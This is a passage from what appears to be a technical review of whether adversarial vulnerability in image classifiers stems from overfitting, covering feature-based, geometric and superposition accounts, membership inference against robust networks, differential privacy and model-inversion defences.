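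Their evidence from real networks comes from adversarial distillation, in which a student network learns from the predicted probabilities of a robust teacher instead of fixed labels. Robust overfitting in the student was milder when the teacher was a copy of the same architecture saved at its highest robust accuracy, and worse when the copy was saved at the end of training. More robust teachers did not always produce more robust students. Teachers that were uncertain about the unlearnable images were generally better than teachers that were confident about them. Their theory predicts this, because a student can match an uncertain teacher with less memorization of those images.

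## The case that adversarial vulnerability does not come from overfitting

### Many small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples mainly because they are too linear. Earlier explanations had attributed the vulnerability to overfitting and the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

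An attacker who can change each input coordinate by up to ε can shift a linear classifier's score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights, which grows with the number of coordinates. With 10,000 coordinates, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the maximum shift is 10. Changes of the same size with random signs largely cancel, and typically shift the score by only about 0.1.

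Designers of deep networks choose units that behave almost linearly because such units are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore attacked deep networks as if they were linear, moving every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this single step produced an error rate of 99.9% for softmax regression, which has no hidden layers, and 89.4% for a deep network.

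The theory is wrong in some details. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version lie on different linear pieces of the network, and that the network is less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The attack can still work because the loss only has to keep rising.

Linearity also does not rule out overfitting, since the weights the attacker exploits may be mostly noise. They are in Schmidt and colleagues' example with 10,000 coordinates and a single training point, where the robust error is 72%.

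### Attacks that transfer

Transfer, where an attack designed for one model also fools another, is stronger evidence against overfitting. In the example by Schmidt and colleagues, the noise in the weights of a second classifier trained on a different data point is independent of the noise in the first. An attack on the first classifier therefore mostly cancels out in the second, raising its error only from 0.34% to 0.45%.

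Goodfellow and colleagues report that models often misclassify each other's adversarial examples, even when they have different architectures or disjoint training sets, and that they often agree on the wrong label. They tested two simpler models on adversarial examples made for a deep network. When a simpler model and the deep network were both wrong, softmax regression chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and a radial basis function network, which is far from linear, did so 54.3% of the time. They explain this by arguing that networks resemble the linear classifier for the same task, which learns similar weights from different training samples because it generalizes.

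Transfer is evidence against overfitting only if the models learn from different examples, since two models trained on the same wrong labels could memorize the same errors. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an ensemble of twelve networks on MNIST with different random seeds. Attacks on a single network gave the whole ensemble an error rate of 87.9%, so the vulnerability was not an accident of one random seed, but it could still have come from the training set they shared. Transfer is also incomplete, so some weaknesses may be specific to one model.

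### Fragile patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that attackers exploit patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as a function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For labels y of 1 and −1, a feature is useful but non-robust if

E[y f(x)] > 0, but E[min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y f(x + δ)] < 0

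In words, the feature agrees with the label on average, but an attacker can reverse the agreement.

They analyse such features for two classes with normal distributions. Suppose that the first coordinate, x₁, has mean 1 or −1, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 0.5. The second, x₂, has mean 0.02 or −0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.005. The most accurate classifier uses the sign of x₁ + 200x₂ and makes about four errors per million inputs. But an attacker who can move an input by 0.04 fools it 99.6% of the time. A classifier that uses only x₁ misclassifies 2.3% of inputs normally and 2.7% under the same attack.

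In this example, the vulnerable classifier is the best one for the population, so even unlimited data would not remove the vulnerability. In Tanay and Griffin's boundary-tilting example, by contrast, the fragile coordinate is pure noise.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

To test whether real networks use non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong. For each training image, they chose a target class and changed the image slightly so that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 assigned it to that class. They then labeled the altered image with the target class. For example, an image of a cat that the network now classified as a dog was labeled "dog", although it still looked like a cat.

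In one version of these images, they chose the target class at random, and in the other, the true class determined it. They then trained new networks on the images in the ordinary way and tested them on unaltered images with the correct labels. Their second dataset, Restricted ImageNet, groups photographs of animals into nine classes.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet (%) |
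|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random target | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, target set by the true class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row is the most striking. Suppose every cat in the training set is labeled "dog" and every dog is labeled "horse". A network that learned what dogs look like to people would call a dog in the test set a horse. To label it correctly, the network has to use a pattern that the attack added to the cats and that unaltered dogs also contain. If the attack had exploited only patterns peculiar to the first network's training sample, they would not help with new images, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be no better than the 10% expected by chance. The ImageNet result is harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 original categories are dogs. If all categories are equally common, always answering "dog" would be right 58% of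 the time.

Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a set of this kind. The architectures that learned more from it were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples after ordinary training. This supports the idea that attacks transfer because different networks learn the same fragile patterns.

In a companion experiment, they removed non-robust features from the data. They started each new image from an unrelated one, so that other features would not predict the label, and altered it until it produced nearly the same activations as the original in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images gave a network with good accuracy both with and without an attack. When they generated the images using an ordinarily trained network instead, the network trained on them had almost no robustness. The same training method can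 therefore produce a robust or a vulnerable network, depending on the patterns in the data.

These experiments are strong evidence that overfitting is not needed for adversarial vulnerability. They do not measure how much of the vulnerability comes from patterns that generalize, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes may contribute.

### Replies to the feature account

One objection is that the altered images might also contain robust clues to their new labels. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh, who found that this leakage could account for a small part of the test accuracy when the targets were random. Leakage cannot explain the result when the true class determines the target, because robust features then indicate the wrong class.

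Preetum Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples are "just bugs". According to Ilyas and colleagues, Nakkiran constructed attacks that do not transfer between models, and found that a network trained on the resulting images did not learn to classify ordinary ones. An attacker can therefore fool a network without using any pattern that generalizes. Overfitting could explain such attacks, but a weakness specific to one network could also come from its random starting weights. Ilyas and colleagues see the result as support for their account of transfer, since the attacks that did not transfer were also useless as training data.

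*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are really useful, because Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from supervised models, which learn from labelled examples. If only supervised models can use these features, adversarial vulnerability may come partly from how the models learn, not just from the images. But the features would still improve accuracy on new images, so relying on them would not be overfitting in the sense of a generalization gap.

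### The distance to the nearest mistake

In high dimensions, a classifier's mistakes can be extremely rare and still lie close to almost every input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. One network trained on 50 million different points and made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet an attack that moved points only along the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

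They proved that this distance has a limit that depends on the error rate and not on the model. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest mistake in n dimensions is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. The distance is greatest when all the mistakes form a single cap around one pole. But in high dimensions almost all of a sphere's surface is close to the equator, so even a small cap has to extend nearly that far.

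For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10. Doubling the limit requires reducing the error rate to about 1.7 in a million. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, with three architectures and five training-set sizes, and all of them were close to the limit as long as their errors were frequent enough to measure.

The theorem concerns total error, whatever its cause, so overfitting can contribute to adversarial vulnerability by raising that error. A simpler network, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid, learned to separate the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples when trained on an unlimited supply of new points. When it was trained on a million points, well over half of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length and adversarial examples reappeared. The limited sample caused this vulnerability, but an ordinary test would not have detected any overfitting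 because the error was too small to measure directly.

But more data is not always enough to prevent adversarial examples. When Gilmer and colleagues started this network from a perfect solution, further training reduced its average test loss but brought them back. Greater confidence on typical points can lower the average loss even if the network misclassifies rare points.

The geometry explains less of the vulnerability on real images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of mistakes that covered 1% of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had mistakes at an average distance of only 1.3, so it was much more vulnerable than its error rate required.

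### When no classifier can be robust

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved limits that apply even to a classifier with no errors. Suppose that every pixel lies between 0 and 1, and that U is the highest density of a class relative to an even spread over all possible images. If the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images to this class, then the chance that a random image from the class is misclassified, or that a change of length ε can make it so, is at least

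1 − U exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

If two classes each fill half of the space evenly, U is 2. With ε = 0.5, about the perturbation limit that Rice and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, at least 87% of the images in one of the classes are vulnerable. This holds for any classifier, including one chosen without any data, so the argument does not depend on overfitting.

The crucial assumption is that the images are spread out. At ε = 0.5, the guarantee disappears once U exceeds about 15. If a class used only half the range of each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 coordinates, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷², and the theorem would give no guarantee for changes shorter than about 18, while the largest possible distance between two images is about 55.

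The theorem also applies to the correct labels. If it guaranteed a successful attack on nearly every image, a small change could also alter the correct label of nearly every image in some class. People easily recognize images after typical attacks, so real image classes must be too concentrated for the theorem to explain why the attacks fool networks but not people. Ilyas and colleagues similarly object that geometry cannot rule out robust classifiers, because adversarial training produces reasonably robust ones.

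High dimension alone does not explain adversarial vulnerability. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the minimum change needed to defeat every classifier grows in proportion to the length of the images. In their experiments, networks for CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable than networks for enlarged MNIST images of almost the same dimension, with or without adversarial training. The researchers suggest that CIFAR-10's more varied images impose a stricter limit on robustness.

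### Attacks on and off the data manifold

Researchers often picture natural images as lying on a curved surface, called the data manifold, within the space of possible pixel values. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) found that attacks staying on this surface behave very differently from those that leave it.

"Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization" uses images of the letters A to J, generated by rotating, shifting, scaling and slanting characters from 1,000 fonts. Because this process is known, an attack can stay on the manifold of valid images by changing the rotation, position, scale or slant, or leave it by changing pixels directly. Ordinary pixel attacks left the manifold almost at right angles, and the valid image nearest to the attacked one was nearly always the original.

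They then trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell. This is expected, because a misclassified image on the manifold is a test error that an attacker has searched for. But the success rate of pixel attacks on ordinarily trained networks hardly changed. Results were similar for handwritten characters, clothing and faces, where Stutz and colleagues had to approximate the manifold with a generative model. However, the link between test error and on-manifold attacks was weaker for clothing.

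This is good evidence that ordinary overfitting is not the main reason undefended networks fail against pixel attacks. One concern is that the attack in the main experiments, which could change each pixel by 30% of its range, may have been too strong for any realistic amount of data to help. But the experiments on faces also measured the average size of the changes and led to the same conclusion.

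The exception was adversarial training, where more data reduced both test error and the success of pixel attacks. This agrees with the large robust gaps that Schmidt and colleagues found in adversarially trained networks. The results therefore do not rule out that overfitting contributes to adversarial vulnerability in such networks.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) make a more direct comparison in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They trained a separate network for each pair of classes in three datasets and attacked both the training and test images. The table gives the median results over pairs of consecutive classes.

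| Dataset | Accuracy, training / test (%) | Images open to attack, training / test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.70 / 95.80 | 91.88 / 89.96 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.51 / 99.40 | 53.58 / 53.01 |
| German traffic signs | 98.32 / 98.51 | 77.53 / 77.00 |

The training images were no less vulnerable to adversarial attack than new ones, so closing the generalization gap would barely have reduced the vulnerability. Memorized wrong labels could still be partly responsible, since they can make training and new images equally vulnerable.

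Sutton and colleagues also explain how a network can appear stable. In n dimensions, a random change typically has only about 1/√n of its length in any one direction, such as toward the decision boundary. On each vulnerable CIFAR-10 test image, they tried 2,000 random changes up to five times as long as the smallest successful attack they had found. At least one of these changes caused an error on only 2.57% of the images.

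### More features than dimensions

Two papers from 2025 examine how networks store information as a possible cause of adversarial vulnerability. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features must overlap. When few features are active at once, the overlaps cause little interference, but an attacker can activate many unrelated features together. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, activating each of them by 0.2 changes the reading of the target by 1.

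Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Making the features active less often increased superposition, and vulnerability rose with it, except for a dip at one arrangement where pairs of features share a direction with opposite signs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

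The evidence from ResNet-18 is less direct because nobody can measure or control superposition exactly in such a network. It comes from sparse autoencoders, which are trained to describe a network's activations with only a few features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack also increased the average number of active features from 126 to 351.

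In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) designed a task in which they could calculate the best attack. Each input contains evidence for k classes, the correct label is the class with the most evidence, and a linear network has to pass this evidence through m dimensions. When m was smaller than k, the changes found by a standard attack had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated ones, where 1 means the same direction. When m equalled k, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed, because any change that altered the network's prediction also altered the correct label.

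In this task every part of the input carries real evidence, and the attacks work only when the network has to compress the input. Vulnerability can therefore depend on the network as well as the data, whereas the feature account might suggest that it depends on the data alone. Superposition can also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the evidence for different classes was independent, networks with different random seeds arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate was 98% when strong correlations in the inputs forced the networks into similar arrangements.

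Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. The overlaps between classes in that layer predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and that its importance probably varies between networks. Their account therefore does not exclude overfitting.

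Stevinson and colleagues warn that regularization, a remedy for overfitting, may create vulnerabilities. They found that without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6. The correlation, which measures how closely attacks follow the overlaps, rose from 0.14 to 0.79. But it does not measure how often attacks succeed, so this experiment does not establish that weight decay made the networks easier to fool.

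## Direct tests of the link between dependence and robustness

Several groups have studied dependence on training data and adversarial robustness in the same networks. Some made a network robust and then checked whether its dependence on the training set had changed. Others limited some form of dependence and then attacked the network. If dependence were a major cause of vulnerability, both should usually decrease together.

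### Membership inference against robust networks

*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) compared ordinary networks with networks trained using one of six defences. Three are versions of adversarial training. The other three are verified defences, which train the network to minimise a provable upper bound on the loss that any allowed change to the input could cause.

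They then tried membership inference on each network, using its confidence in the correct label for either the image itself or an adversarial version of it. Adversarial versions help the attacker against robust networks because these networks usually resist changes to their training images better than changes to new ones. Against the verified defences, the attacker could also use the provable worst-case confidence.

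On Yale Face, a set of face photographs, the best attack had an advantage of 11.7% against the ordinary network and up to 52.1% against a defended one, about 4.5 times as much. The largest increase was about twofold on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST and 3.5-fold on CIFAR-10. All six defences increased the risk on Yale Face. The verified defences reduced it on Fashion-MNIST, contrary to Song and colleagues' statement that all six increase it. These defences could not handle the large network used for the full CIFAR-10 dataset.

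| Dataset | Training method | Robust accuracy, training / test (%) | Robust gap (points) | Membership advantage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0 / 0 | 0 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, distributional | 40.6 / 25.9 | 14.6 | 34.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, difference-based | 76.1 / 46.5 | 29.6 | 34.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, standard | 96.1 / 46.6 | 49.5 | 51.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 4.4 / 4.1 | 0.2 | 14.2 |
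| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial, distributional | 67.6 / 51.6 | 16.0 | 19.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial, difference-based | 90.1 / 72.4 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial, standard | 96.9 / 68.1 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Verified, duality | 65.8 / 65.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Verified, abstract interpretation | 74.1 / 73.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Verified, interval bounds | 82.6 / 78.4 | 4.2 | 5.3 |

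Among the defended networks, the membership advantage follows the robust gap much more closely than it follows robust accuracy on new images. Standard and difference-based adversarial training gave the same robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10, but standard adversarial training leaked far more about the training set. On Fashion-MNIST, the network trained with interval bounds was the most robust on new images, yet its membership advantage was less than half that of the ordinary network. A network can therefore be robust without revealing much about its training set, although this one was less accurate on unaltered test images (86.3%, compared with 92.2%).

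In an experiment by Song and colleagues, membership leakage grew with robust overfitting while ordinary overfitting hardly changed. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on adversarial versions of half, three quarters or all of the training images and left the rest unaltered. The ordinary gap was 12.2, 13.3 and 12.7 points, while the robust gap rose from 33 to 43 to 49 points and the membership advantage from 34% to 44% to 51%. Even an attacker who looked only at unaltered images did better as the robust gap grew.

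These attacks also give lower bounds on how much the networks depend on their training data. If coin tosses had chosen the training images and the attacks had worked equally well, the 75.7% accuracy of the best attack on the standard adversarially trained network would imply at least 0.20 bits of information about whether each image was in the training set. The 57.4% attack accuracy on the ordinary network would imply at least 0.016 bits. Over 50,000 images, these bounds come to about 10,000 and 800 bits. A better attack might narrow the difference between the two networks.

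A test that removed training images gave a similar result. Song and colleagues removed ten CIFAR-10 images at a time, retrained the network, and measured how much its confidence on the missing images changed. Across 60 images, the changes were larger for adversarially trained networks. Some of the change may come from random variation between training runs, but the result fits their explanation that adversarial training gives each training image more influence by making the network's predictions constant in a small region around it.

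The same explanation applies to the verified defences on Fashion-MNIST. Those networks classified only 75% to 90% of the unaltered training images correctly, so they had not fitted the images well enough to reveal that they were used in training. When Song and colleagues cut CIFAR-10 to 10,000 training images, a smaller network with a verified defence could fit them. The membership attack's accuracy then rose from 71.5% without the defence to 78.5% with a perturbation budget of 0.75/255. At larger budgets the network fitted the images less well, and the attack's accuracy fell.

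### Flatter minima after adversarial training

Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with larger and larger perturbations and used Fisher information to estimate the information in the weights. As the perturbations grew, the weights could tolerate more noise before the predictions changed. By this measure, adversarial training reduces how much information a network stores about its dataset.

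The two findings are compatible because they concern different parts of the dependence. Terzi and colleagues approximate I(W;S) with an expression that depends on a product of two factors. They measured only the first, the Fisher information F, which describes how strongly the predictions respond to the weights. The second describes how far the weights move when the training set changes.

A single weight shows how the two factors can pull in opposite directions. Suppose that the trained value of the weight has a normal distribution across training sets, with standard deviation s, and that the measurement adds noise with variance 1/F. The noisy weight then carries

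½ log( 1 + s²F )

nats about the training set. With F = 100 and s = 0.1, this is 0.35 nats. If adversarial training lowered F to 25 but raised s to 0.4, the information would rise to 0.80 nats, even though the minimum had become four times flatter. These numbers are invented, but the influence of removed images in the experiments by Song and colleagues suggests that the second factor may well increase.

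The size of the weights also affects the full measure of information in them, because it contributes to the divergence from the prior. Terzi and colleagues expected adversarial training to shrink the weights, but found that it did so only when the perturbations had a length greater than 1. Their curve therefore doesn't show whether this measure falls for smaller perturbations.

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised the ordinary gap in Song and colleagues' networks from 5.0 to 12.7 points. If it also made those networks flatter, then the flatness-based estimate fell while overfitting rose. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different networks and attacker limits. Still, it is a reason not to use flatness alone to compare overfitting between ordinary and adversarial training.

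Terzi and colleagues cite better transfer to new tasks as a benefit of lower information. They took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and retrained little more than the last layer on other datasets. On photographed house numbers, adversarially trained networks reached 58.3% accuracy and ordinary ones 36.6%. But ordinary networks did better when the new task resembled the old one. After training on ImageNet, they reached 53.6% on bird species, and adversarially trained networks reached 35.9%. The kinds of feature each network learned could explain both results, regardless of how much information the network contained about individual training images.

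### Exceptions with little data

*Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (Hayes, 2020) showed that adversarial training does not always increase leakage. The theory covers linear classifiers and inputs labelled 1 or −1. Each input coordinate is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and a mean of μ for one label and −μ for the other. Hayes defines overfitting as the difference between the average loss on new examples and on training examples, where the loss is a linear function of the classifier's score.

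Ordinary training gives a coordinate a positive weight if the average of the coordinate times the label over the training set is above zero, and a negative weight if it is below zero. The true value of this average is μ, so chance determines the weight only when the training-set average falls near zero. Adversarial training moves the threshold from zero to ε, the attacker's budget. If ε is closer to μ than zero is, chance determines the weight more often.

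Hayes proved that for ε below μ, adversarial training widens the loss gap once the training set exceeds a certain size. When μ and σ are both 1 and ε is 0.5, two examples are enough. For ε = 2μ, adversarial training narrows the gap at every sample size. But a change of 2μ in every coordinate turns a typical input of one class into a typical input of the other, so the correct label should change too. Hayes accepts this objection but replies that the analysis concerns how the training procedure affects privacy, not the correct labels of the altered inputs.

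The experiments used a realistic perturbation budget of 8/255. With 200 to 500 training images from CIFAR-10, adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks resisted membership inference better than ordinary ones. With more images, both kinds of network leaked less, but leakage fell faster for the ordinary networks, which became the more resistant of the two. This agrees with Schmidt and colleagues' finding that more data helps ordinary learning sooner than robust learning. At the dataset's usual size, standard adversarial training increased leakage.

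### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a direct way to limit a model's dependence on its training set. Training is κ-differentially private if replacing one training example changes the probability of any set of possible models by a factor of at most e^κ. (The usual symbol for κ is ε, which here stands for the attacker's budget. Many practical methods also allow a small extra probability, which is set to zero below.)

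The definition limits CMI. Consider an observer who knows all the candidate examples and every coin toss except one. The two possible results of that toss lead to similar distributions over models, with a KL divergence of at most κ²/2 between them. Adding up over n coins gives

CMI ≤ nκ²/2

nats, a result that Steinke and Zakynthinou proved. Putting this into their bound on the generalization gap, √( 2 CMI / n ), gives simply κ. At κ = 1, the bound is 1 and therefore guarantees nothing.

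Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, proved a stronger bound of

(e^κ − 1) / (e^κ + 1)

which is 0.46 at κ = 1. The worst case is an event that has probability 0.73 when a given example is in the training set and 0.27 when another example replaces it. The ratio between these probabilities is e, the most that κ = 1 allows, and their difference is 0.46. The bound is still weak at common levels of privacy. In experiments with face photographs, they used values of κ from about 2 to 12, and at κ = 2 the bound is already 0.76.

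This bound holds for any quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on a model and an example, including whether an attacker can fool the model on that example. Private training therefore limits the robust gap as well as the ordinary one, but it does not limit the robust error. For example, the pixel-summing classifier described earlier is perfectly private (κ = 0) because it is chosen before anyone sees the data, but it is robust only if it rounds the pixels first. Privacy alone therefore does not determine how robust a network will be, and experiments with different training methods can give conflicting results.

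Kulynych and colleagues tested part of this idea in adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Private training normally limits the length of each example's gradient and then adds noise. They added only the noise, which gives no formal privacy guarantee but reduces accuracy less. The robust gap was about 30 percentage points without noise and below 10 points at every noise level they tried.

The effect on robust error was less clear. A little noise raised robust accuracy on new images to about the level of early stopping, but more noise lowered it. The robust gap stayed small in both cases, so at the higher noise levels it must have closed because the network did worse on attacked training images. Adding noise is close to a direct intervention on dependence, since the training objective and data stay the same, and the results suggest that the robust gap responds to it much more reliably than robust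 error does.

### Defences against image reconstruction

Some privacy defences against model inversion try to reduce the information that a network's internal activations carry about its input. Model inversion is an attack that uses a trained network to reconstruct what a class looks like, such as the face of a person the network recognizes. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) tested whether the defences work by reducing this information.

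The experiments measured the dependence between inputs and activations with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is easier to compute than mutual information. On a dataset of celebrity faces, a separate network recognized the right person in 88% of reconstructions from an undefended network. One defence, TL-DMI, uses the private images to adjust only part of a network trained on other data. It cut this rate to 19%, but HSIC stayed between about 72 and 73 at all four points measured in the network.

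Another defence, BiDO, penalizes HSIC directly. With its usual settings, it did not lower HSIC, and the attack succeeded 78% of the time. When Torp and colleagues changed the penalty so that HSIC fell below 10 at three of the four places, the attack succeeded slightly more often, at 82%. Lower HSIC was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for privacy against this attack.

They then attacked the same networks with adversarial examples. At the usual limit of 8/255, every network misclassified every image, so they tried much smaller changes. When the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.0005 of its range, about an eighth of one step on the standard 256-level scale, the undefended network still classified 90% of the faces correctly, while the network with TL-DMI classified none correctly.

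Across 18 networks, including the undefended ones, a regression on ordinary accuracy and on robust accuracy at three small budgets explained about 93% of the variation in how often reconstruction succeeded. Ordinary accuracy added almost nothing to the prediction. The close fit is less impressive than it sounds because the regression used four predictors on so few networks, and at the smallest budget robust accuracy was nearly the same as ordinary accuracy for most networks. The trade-off also had exceptions. In one ResNet-18, a defence called MID reduced successful reconstructions from 63% to 39% and raised robust accuracy from 8% to 17% at a budget of 0.0025, though it lowered robust accuracy from 75% to 45% at 0.0005.

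Torp and colleagues provide stronger evidence from an intervention. They altered training images so that the network misclassified them, then trained it to give them that wrong label. This makes the network more likely to rely on non-robust features, which look meaningless to people and so help little in reconstructing a face. They randomly assigned five of ten networks to this method. The share of successful reconstructions was 84% without the method and 6.5% with it.

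The paper's experiments do not measure I(W;S), so they cannot show that it has nothing to do with privacy, as the title could suggest. HSIC here measures the dependence of activations on an input, and model inversion recovers the general appearance of a class. One of the paper's tests shows how different that is from dependence on individual training examples. A network trained on faces with randomly permuted labels fitted 99.6% of those labels but got only 0.1% of new examples right. Model inversion failed against this network. Yet anyone could identify its training examples almost perfectly by checking whether it gave the permuted label, so its CMI must be close to the maximum.

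In another test, more than 97% of the pixels were deleted from every training image before training. Reconstruction still succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 63% for a network trained on complete images and stopped early at a similar accuracy. A network can evidently reveal what a class looks like without storing complete copies of the training images.

### Input compression and random noise

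Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding generalization error with input compression*, also studied the information a network keeps about its input. They tested a proposed bound on the generalization gap that uses I(X;Z), the mutual information in bits between an input X and the network's final representation Z. With probability 1 − β, the gap should be less than

√( ( 2^I(X;Z) + log(1/β) ) / (2n) )

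The reasoning is that the representation sorts inputs into about 2^I(X;Z) clusters and treats all inputs in a cluster alike. With two labels, there are 2^(2^I(X;Z)) ways to label the clusters, and the logarithm of that number replaces the usual measure of the hypothesis class's size. For 500 training examples and β = 5%, the bound is 0.26 at 6 bits and 0.51 at 8 bits, so two more bits make it useless.

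To make I(X;Z) measurable, they used the limit of infinitely wide networks, in which training has an exact solution. In one example, they trained on 500 satellite images to distinguish pasture from sea or lakes. As they increased the regularization, the bound fell from 50% to 23% to 15%, and the gap between accuracy on the training images and accuracy on new images with added random noise fell from 38% to 19% to 10%.

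So greater compression went with greater robustness in this example. But the changes were random, and a network can withstand random noise while remaining vulnerable to a much smaller deliberate change. The paper also calls it a coincidence that the bound exceeded the noisy gap, because stronger noise would have pushed the gap above the bound.

The bound is unreliable. It should hold for about 95% of models, but in a test of thousands of models, it held for only 59% on CIFAR-10 and 45% on house numbers. It held for all models on handwritten digits and clothing, and for 94% on satellite images. The derivation replaces exact counts of clusters with estimates based on typical inputs, and these estimates may not suit small samples of complex images. Even where the bound holds, it concerns I(X;Z) rather than I(W;S).

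### Detecting dependence with adversarial examples

Adversarial examples can also be used to detect dependence. Researchers reuse the same test sets for years and tend to publish the models that score best, so published models may depend on test images they were never trained on. Russo and Zou analysed the same selection problem, with genes in place of models. *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári, 2019) introduces a test for this dependence that needs no new data.

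The test compares the ordinary error rate with a second estimate of the same quantity. For each image that the model classifies correctly, a search looks for a slightly shifted version that the model gets wrong. If it finds one, that version replaces the original. Images that the model already gets wrong stay as they are. The new set contains too many errors, so each error receives a weight of

1 / (1 + k)

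where k is the number of correctly classified images that the search would turn into this particular wrong one.

Suppose there are six equally likely images. The model gets only image A wrong, so its true error is 1/6. The search shifts both B and C to A. Three of the six possible draws then end at A, and each is given a weight of one third, so the weighted average error is also 1/6. Suppose also that researchers chose the model because it did well on a test set containing only B and D. Its test error is zero, but the weighted estimate is 1/6, because shifting B to A reveals an error that choosing the model on this test set had hidden.

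If the model and the test set are independent, both estimates are correct on average, so their expected difference is zero. Werpachowski and colleagues calculate this difference for each image and use a standard probability inequality to test whether the average is too large to be due to chance. The weights are correct only if an image and its shifted version are equally likely in the population and have the same correct label.

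The first experiment tested whether the method could detect the dependence of VGG16, an image network, on its ImageNet training set. With all 1,271,167 training images, the method rejected independence with 99.9994% confidence. On the 50,000 test images, it found no sign of dependence, with a p-value of 0.96. For ResNet-50, combining 120 separately trained networks gave a p-value of 1.

The results on the test set are weak evidence that these models had not overfitted to it. Werpachowski and colleagues also applied the method to training samples of about the same size as the test set, and it failed to detect dependence there, even though dependence on a training set should be far stronger. They acknowledge that the method may lack statistical power. Weaker ways of choosing the shifts did not detect the dependence even with the whole training set.

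Werpachowski and colleagues made a stronger claim in the first version of *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, from March 2019, but later removed it. They reported strong evidence that two network designs had overfitted to the CIFAR-10 test set. They enlarged the images to make room for shifts and trained one of the designs 1,250 times. The test rejected independence with 97% confidence for that design as a whole, but with only about 40% confidence for a typical single network.

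The final version leaves out the CIFAR-10 experiments. According to a footnote, the method does not apply to datasets whose images are centred, such as CIFAR-10. In such a dataset, a shifted image is less likely than the original, so the weights are wrong and the two estimates can differ even if the model is independent of the test set. The 97% figure is therefore not good evidence of overfitting.

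The method shows that adversarial examples can be used to detect dependence, but a high rate of successful attacks does not indicate it, because the weights remove the effect of vulnerability. Even if an attacker fools a network on most of the test images, the weighted estimate will agree with the ordinary error rate on average if the network is independent of those images.

### A more decisive experiment

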